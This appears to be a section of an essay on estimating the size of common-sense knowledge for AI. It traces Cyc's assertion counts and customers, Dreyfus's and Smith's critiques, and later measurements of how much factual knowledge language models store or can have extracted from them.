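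Some assertions were quick to enter because they were simple, such as "Surgeons are doctors". The million assertions that Cyc had in 1995 took 100 person-years, an average of only 12 minutes each. Between 2004 and 2008 Cycorp also built a Terrorism Knowledge Base with more than 200,000 assertions recording specialised facts, such as the year in which a militant group was founded. An intelligence specialist with a little training could enter up to 100 of these an hour. At 100 an hour, 27 million assertions would take only 135 person-years.

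Hardly anyone knows when a given militant group was founded, so by Lenat's definition such facts are not common sense. This makes it misleading to say that Cyc got 30 per cent of the way to 100 million. Davis and Marcus complained in 2015 that outsiders could not tell what fraction of Cyc dealt with common sense and what fraction served applications such as medical records or terrorism. Without that breakdown, the growth from one million to 30 million is a poor measure of how much everyday knowledge Cyc gained. It also does not show that the original estimates were too low, since a project can keep adding specialised facts after it has covered what everybody knows.

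### What Cyc was used for

Cycorp pointed to paying customers as evidence that Cyc's knowledge was useful. *Wired*'s profile of Lenat, reposted as *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), reported that Goldman Sachs had used Cyc to monitor its technology systems. Lucid, a company set up to sell Cyc, told *MIT Technology Review* that it was developing a personal assistant and working with banks. Cycorp also listed an oil company that used Cyc to predict breakdowns at its pumping stations and a semiconductor manufacturer that used it to trace the causes of faulty chips.

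The best-documented customer is the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group that used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could ask for patients with bacteria after a pericardial window, an operation to drain fluid from around the heart. Cyc listed possible meanings for the phrases, the doctor chose among them, and Cyc turned the result into a database query and explained each match. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had required 120,000 new assertions, about half a per cent of the knowledge base, and that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used in answering were already in it.

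That is the strongest published support for building one large knowledge base instead of many small ones. It would be stronger if Cycorp had shown how many of the reused assertions were common sense, or had compared the system with one built only for the hospital. The doctor, in making choices, also did some of the interpreting that Cyc was supposed to do.

Liu concludes that Cyc failed. According to Liu, all its known commercial uses relied on standard methods for expert systems, database integration and information retrieval, and there is no sign that common sense gave Cycorp an advantage over ordinary software firms. Cycorp sometimes described itself in similar terms. At a 2018 meeting of expert-systems pioneers, its speaker called it the last surviving large expert-systems company.

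Liu is an openly hostile critic, and a lack of published evidence counts for less against a company bound by confidentiality agreements. But those agreements would not have prevented Cycorp from entering a public test of language understanding or showing Cyc learning from an ordinary book. Lenat spent decades promising that ability, and demonstrating it would have been strong advertising. After publishing the essay, Liu wrote to Cycorp to ask how large the knowledge base was, who now led the company and whether Cyc had taken any standard tests, but got no reply.

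## The case that no fixed number exists, and what trained models show

All these estimates assume that common sense consists of statements that can be counted. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus rejected that assumption in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). He argued that everyday understanding is mostly skill, which a list of facts leaves out no matter how long it is.

### Skill and relevance

Beginners at chess follow rules, such as adding up the value of the pieces. A grandmaster sees the right move almost at once, and Dreyfus saw no reason to think that the grandmaster still follows the beginner's rules unconsciously. Feigenbaum had argued that people who learned to tie their shoelaces by a rule must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that this was like saying that people who learned to cycle with training wheels must still be using invisible ones.

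Dreyfus's example against Cyc was gift-giving. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described a society in which people answer a gift with a different one after a delay, because immediately returning an identical object amounts to a refusal. Anyone could write that rule down, but members of the society also sense how long to wait and what to give, and an inventive member may give something unheard of that everyone then recognises as just right. Dreyfus thought that a knowledge base without this skill would fail even as a record of what people know about gifts, because it could not interpret such an innovation. This is a good argument that the list would never be complete, but a weaker one against Lenat's actual aim, since a program could follow most stories about presents without understanding the most original ones.

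Dreyfus also thought that understanding a sentence often requires a body. He borrowed an example from Lenat: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Here "it" means the dog, but if the second sentence were "She pressed her nose up against it," "it" would mean the window. Dreyfus believed that readers work this out by imagining themselves in Mary's place. Lenat answered that Cyc only needed descriptions of perception, emotion and movement detailed enough for it to reason about people perceiving, feeling and moving. A television programme about the dispute discussed Madeleine, who was blind from birth, could not read braille with her hands, and had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus pointed out that she still had feelings, a body and long practice in talking to people, so her case could not show what a computer would learn from text.

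An AI with a complete list of facts would still have to find the relevant ones. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives six rules that are enough to conclude that someone watching their daughter take her first step is smiling, including that people love their children and that a first step is a significant accomplishment. The deduction is easy once someone has picked out the six rules, but Cyc has to find them among millions. Dreyfus observed that a program's search slows as its knowledge base grows, whereas people who know more about a situation find the relevant facts faster.

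Lenat acknowledged the slowdown and proposed to fix it with more knowledge. His team would let the program search inefficiently, find out what people know that lets them skip most of the search, and add that to Cyc. Dreyfus objected that these additions are just more facts whose relevance the program has to judge. He imagined a baseball manager using a computer to choose between a batter and a substitute. The substitute has a lower average overall, a higher one in day games, and a lower one against left-handed pitchers. Each new statistic can reverse the choice, but the manager still has to judge which statistics matter in that game.

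Cyc's later history supports both Lenat and Dreyfus. Cyc had a general theorem prover that could in principle derive whatever followed from the knowledge base. The staff switched it off after it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. They relied instead on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, one of which stores chains of locations in advance so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. When Cyc was too slow at a task, the team showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided so many steps, and often built a new reasoner from the answer. This was Lenat's solution, and he and Marcus reported that Cyc could often produce arguments a hundred steps long in seconds. But the shortcuts came from people who already had the sense of relevance that Dreyfus said was missing.

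Minsky thought it unhelpful to divide knowledge into facts and skills, because that division doesn't reflect what the knowledge is for. He suggested sorting it by use, with categories such as when to apply something, what not to do, and how to recover when a method fails. These categories give an AI's builder a list of the kinds of knowledge to supply, but he did not show that statements alone could supply them.

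Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, answered Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He objected that they had gone from broad intuitions about knowledge to a construction plan with little theory in between, and he argued that the meaning of a statement depends on its situation and use. If he was right, a stored sentence is not a complete unit of knowledge, and a count of sentences leaves out part of what a machine needs. Cyc's builders came to rely heavily on context. They named about 10,000 contexts, such as Canadian professional hockey, each with shared assumptions that its assertions did not have to repeat. Lenat and Marcus accepted that nobody could describe most contexts completely, since a description of even one car accident could always include more detail, down to the position of each blade of grass.

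### One rule or 100 million

Lenat and Marcus also gave an example that undermines the idea of a single number, although they meant it to show the value of general rules. Cyc can conclude that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are different individuals. A list of facts about pairs of individuals could also supply this answer, but it would need more than 10<sup>20</sup> entries. A rule that no moose is a mouse covers every pair of a moose and a mouse. Covering the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing this way takes about 100 million rules (10,000 × 10,000), or half that if one rule covers a pair in either order.

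Cyc's staff avoided this by pointing Cyc to the Linnaean taxonomy, biologists' system of nested groups, and adding one rule. If neither of two groups falls within the other, Cyc assumes they share no members.

The taxonomy also adds to the count, because each of the 10,000 kinds needs at least one link to a larger group. The total could approach 20,000 links if every group divides into at least two. The same knowledge can therefore be written as more than 10<sup>20</sup> facts, about 100 million rules, or one rule and 10,000 to 20,000 links.

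Few subjects compress this well. Davis and Marcus point out that any two groups in the animal kingdom are either nested or separate, but categories of people overlap. Galileo was a physicist, an astronomer and a native of Pisa, so Cyc's rule would give wrong answers about him. It is also often unclear how general a rule should be. A pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot but not in the pin. Davis and Marcus ask whether the rule behind this should extend to staples in paper, a spade in the ground, a finger through a knitted mitten, and a pin in water, where the hole fills immediately.

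As with the facts about horses' heads, a bare count depends as much on the encoding as on the knowledge. The knowledge may still have a size. Suppose the builders choose a formal language and the questions the machine must answer. If any finite set of assertions can answer them, there is a smallest such set, though the builders may never find it. They can budget without it if they can forecast how many assertions a particular staff will write with its own methods. Lenat's 1985 plan to watch the rate of new concepts fall could have provided that forecast. Dreyfus's inventive gift-giver is a harder case, because nobody can settle in advance which questions will come up.

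### Letting a machine learn it

If a machine can learn common sense, as Turing hoped, nobody has to count the facts it needs. The main candidates for such a machine are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical settings called parameters. In 2005 Minsky expected large neural networks "to never develop much cleverness". He wrote that they represent all their knowledge as numbers and would be unable to represent the concepts needed to understand those numbers.

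Dreyfus liked that neural networks worked without explicit rules, but he expected them to run into the same problem with common sense. He retold a story, possibly a legend, about an army network that seemed to recognise tanks in a forest but had in fact learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. He argued that a network would generalise in ways that people find stupid unless it already shared their common sense.

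Minsky and Lenat also doubted that a machine could learn common sense from text, because people seldom write it down. Lenat and Marcus suggested searching for "Do people believe that cats can breathe?" The search returned tens of millions of results about related questions but none about that one.

They were right that people rarely write such facts down, but a text can be evidence for a fact without stating it. Cyc's own staff took sentences such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asked what a reader has to know to tell whose head is wet. Replacing "head" with "roof" makes "its" refer to the barn. A language model, a neural network that learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, has access to the same clues. "Head" often appears with horses and "roof" with barns, although hardly anyone writes that horses have heads.

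Researchers turned puzzles of this kind into a test, the Winograd schemas. In "The city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the council, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators. Davis and Marcus wrote in 2015 that no purely linguistic clue could settle such cases. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a later review that Davis and Marcus co-wrote, reports that by 2019 language models with extra training on similar puzzles were solving more than 90 per cent of the schemas.

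A model can score high on short puzzles and still have odd gaps in its common sense. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus reported that ChatGPT first answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. This example is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

The software developer Stephen Wolfram, who had known Lenat since the early 1980s, wrote in an obituary, *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, that he had the impression Lenat never thought neural networks had a chance of solving AI. Yet language models had picked up a lot of common sense without explicit logic in their design, and Wolfram suspected that they could now generate many of the statements in Cyc. He was making an informed guess without access to Cyc, which Lenat had repeatedly promised him but never provided.

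The success of language models counts heavily against Minsky's prediction. It also weakens Dreyfus's case that common sense requires a body, since models learned so much of it from text. But it supports his older claim that competence does not require a list of facts and rules.

### How much a model stores

Researchers can measure how much factual knowledge a language model stores, even though nobody has to list the facts for it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and place of work. They trained models from scratch on short biographies of these people, then calculated the minimum number of bits needed to account for what each model got right. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored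 about one. At the higher rate, the 4 billion bits that Minsky allowed for a lifetime of learning would fit into 2 billion parameters.

A fact in this experiment is a name, an attribute and a value, such as Anya Forger's birthday on 2 October 1996. These facts all have the same form, but they take different amounts of storage. A birthday drawn from 67,200 possible dates takes 16 bits, and one of 300 universities takes about eight. The place of work takes none once the model has learned where each employer has its headquarters, because everyone works at their employer's headquarters. Much of common sense can be inferred in the same way. A model that has learned that dogs are furry needs no extra storage for the fact that Lassie is furry.

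*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a later estimate, by Morris and colleagues in 2025, of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their method separates memorising particular data from learning general patterns, and it counts memorised bits rather than facts. The paper also includes an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise Wikidata, a large public database. None of these figures measures how much of a model's capacity common sense takes up.

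Another approach is to prompt a model to write out the facts it has learned. The GPTKB method starts with one name, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and prompts the model for statements about him. It then does the same for each person, place or thing named in the answers, and repeats the process. A "fact" here is a triple of subject, relation and object. One triple in the first collection, described in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), gives the area of Vienna as 414.87 km².

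| Year | Model | Statements | Things described | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,136 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 |

The newest model produced the fewest statements, but this is weak evidence that it knew the least, because the researchers had changed the method and the statements had become more accurate. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reported that 75.5 per cent of 1,000 statements were true in an automated check. The equivalent figure for the 2026 collection was 92.8 per cent.

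The 2026 method also merges names that refer to the same thing. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million things this way. Counting each name separately would give the eurozone 365 members. Merging reduced that to 30, but the real number is 21.

Some statements are hard to judge on their own because a name like "Munich" may refer to the city or the film. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) found that the share of statements rated true by the automated judge fell from 92.8 to 80 per cent when they withheld the description of the subject. This fits Smith's point that a sentence without its context is not a complete unit of knowledge.

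It is also unclear whether a full list would ever end. The researchers stopped the first run after ten rounds of questions. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tried smaller topics, including ancient Babylon. GPT-4.1-mini finished that topic in all ten standard runs, averaging about 11,700 statements. Repeat runs gave totals of similar size, but any two shared only about a third of their named things word for word. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million statements when the researchers stopped it after 96 hours. Most were made up, and others were off topic, such as those about Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. A model that makes things up can therefore produce an endless list, so such a list is not evidence of endless knowledge.

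Even a complete and accurate list would not measure the common sense that a machine needs. GPTKB queries a model only about named things, so it covers Vienna but not string. The 2025 collection describes more than a million people, as well as films, companies, books and songs, and few of these are known to everybody. A model can also answer questions about facts it would never list, such as whether cats can breathe. It is a coincidence that the 38.4 million statements from GPT-5.1 are close in number to Minsky's thirty-six million items.

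### Combining models with explicit facts

In their paper, published a month before Lenat died, Lenat and Marcus proposed five ways to join a language model to a system like Cyc. Cyc could check a model's output for falsehoods, draw further conclusions from it, and supply the reasoning and sources behind it. Cyc could also generate millions or billions of common-sense statements for models to train on. A model could translate English into Cyc's formal language, so that Cyc gained knowledge faster.

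Lenat and Marcus had tried using GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's language. The output resembled that language but represented the date as what touched the object. They thought that even a garbled translation might save work if Cyc could repair it. For the last proposal, they described a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which Cyc looked for chains of causes to explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. These chains led to further predictions, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level, which researchers could check against patients' records. This is a practical use for explicit reasoning, though the links came from a statistical analysis and not from a language model.

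Two years later, *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) called for a new shared store of knowledge, arguing that the lack of large common-sense knowledge bases holds back practical applications. That is hard to accept as a general claim, given the success of language models. Extracting facts from language models has also weakened the case for writing them by hand. The 38.4 million statements from GPT-5.1 cost about $7,000, excluding the cost of training the model, while Cyc's 30 million assertions cost $200 million.

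The case for explicit rules is stronger where consistency matters or where someone has to check the reasoning. In the 2025 GPTKB collection, most marriages are recorded with one person listed as the other's spouse but not the reverse. A single rule that marriage works both ways would fill in all the missing entries. The model might still have answered correctly if asked about the second spouse, so gaps in the list don't necessarily reflect gaps in what the model can do.
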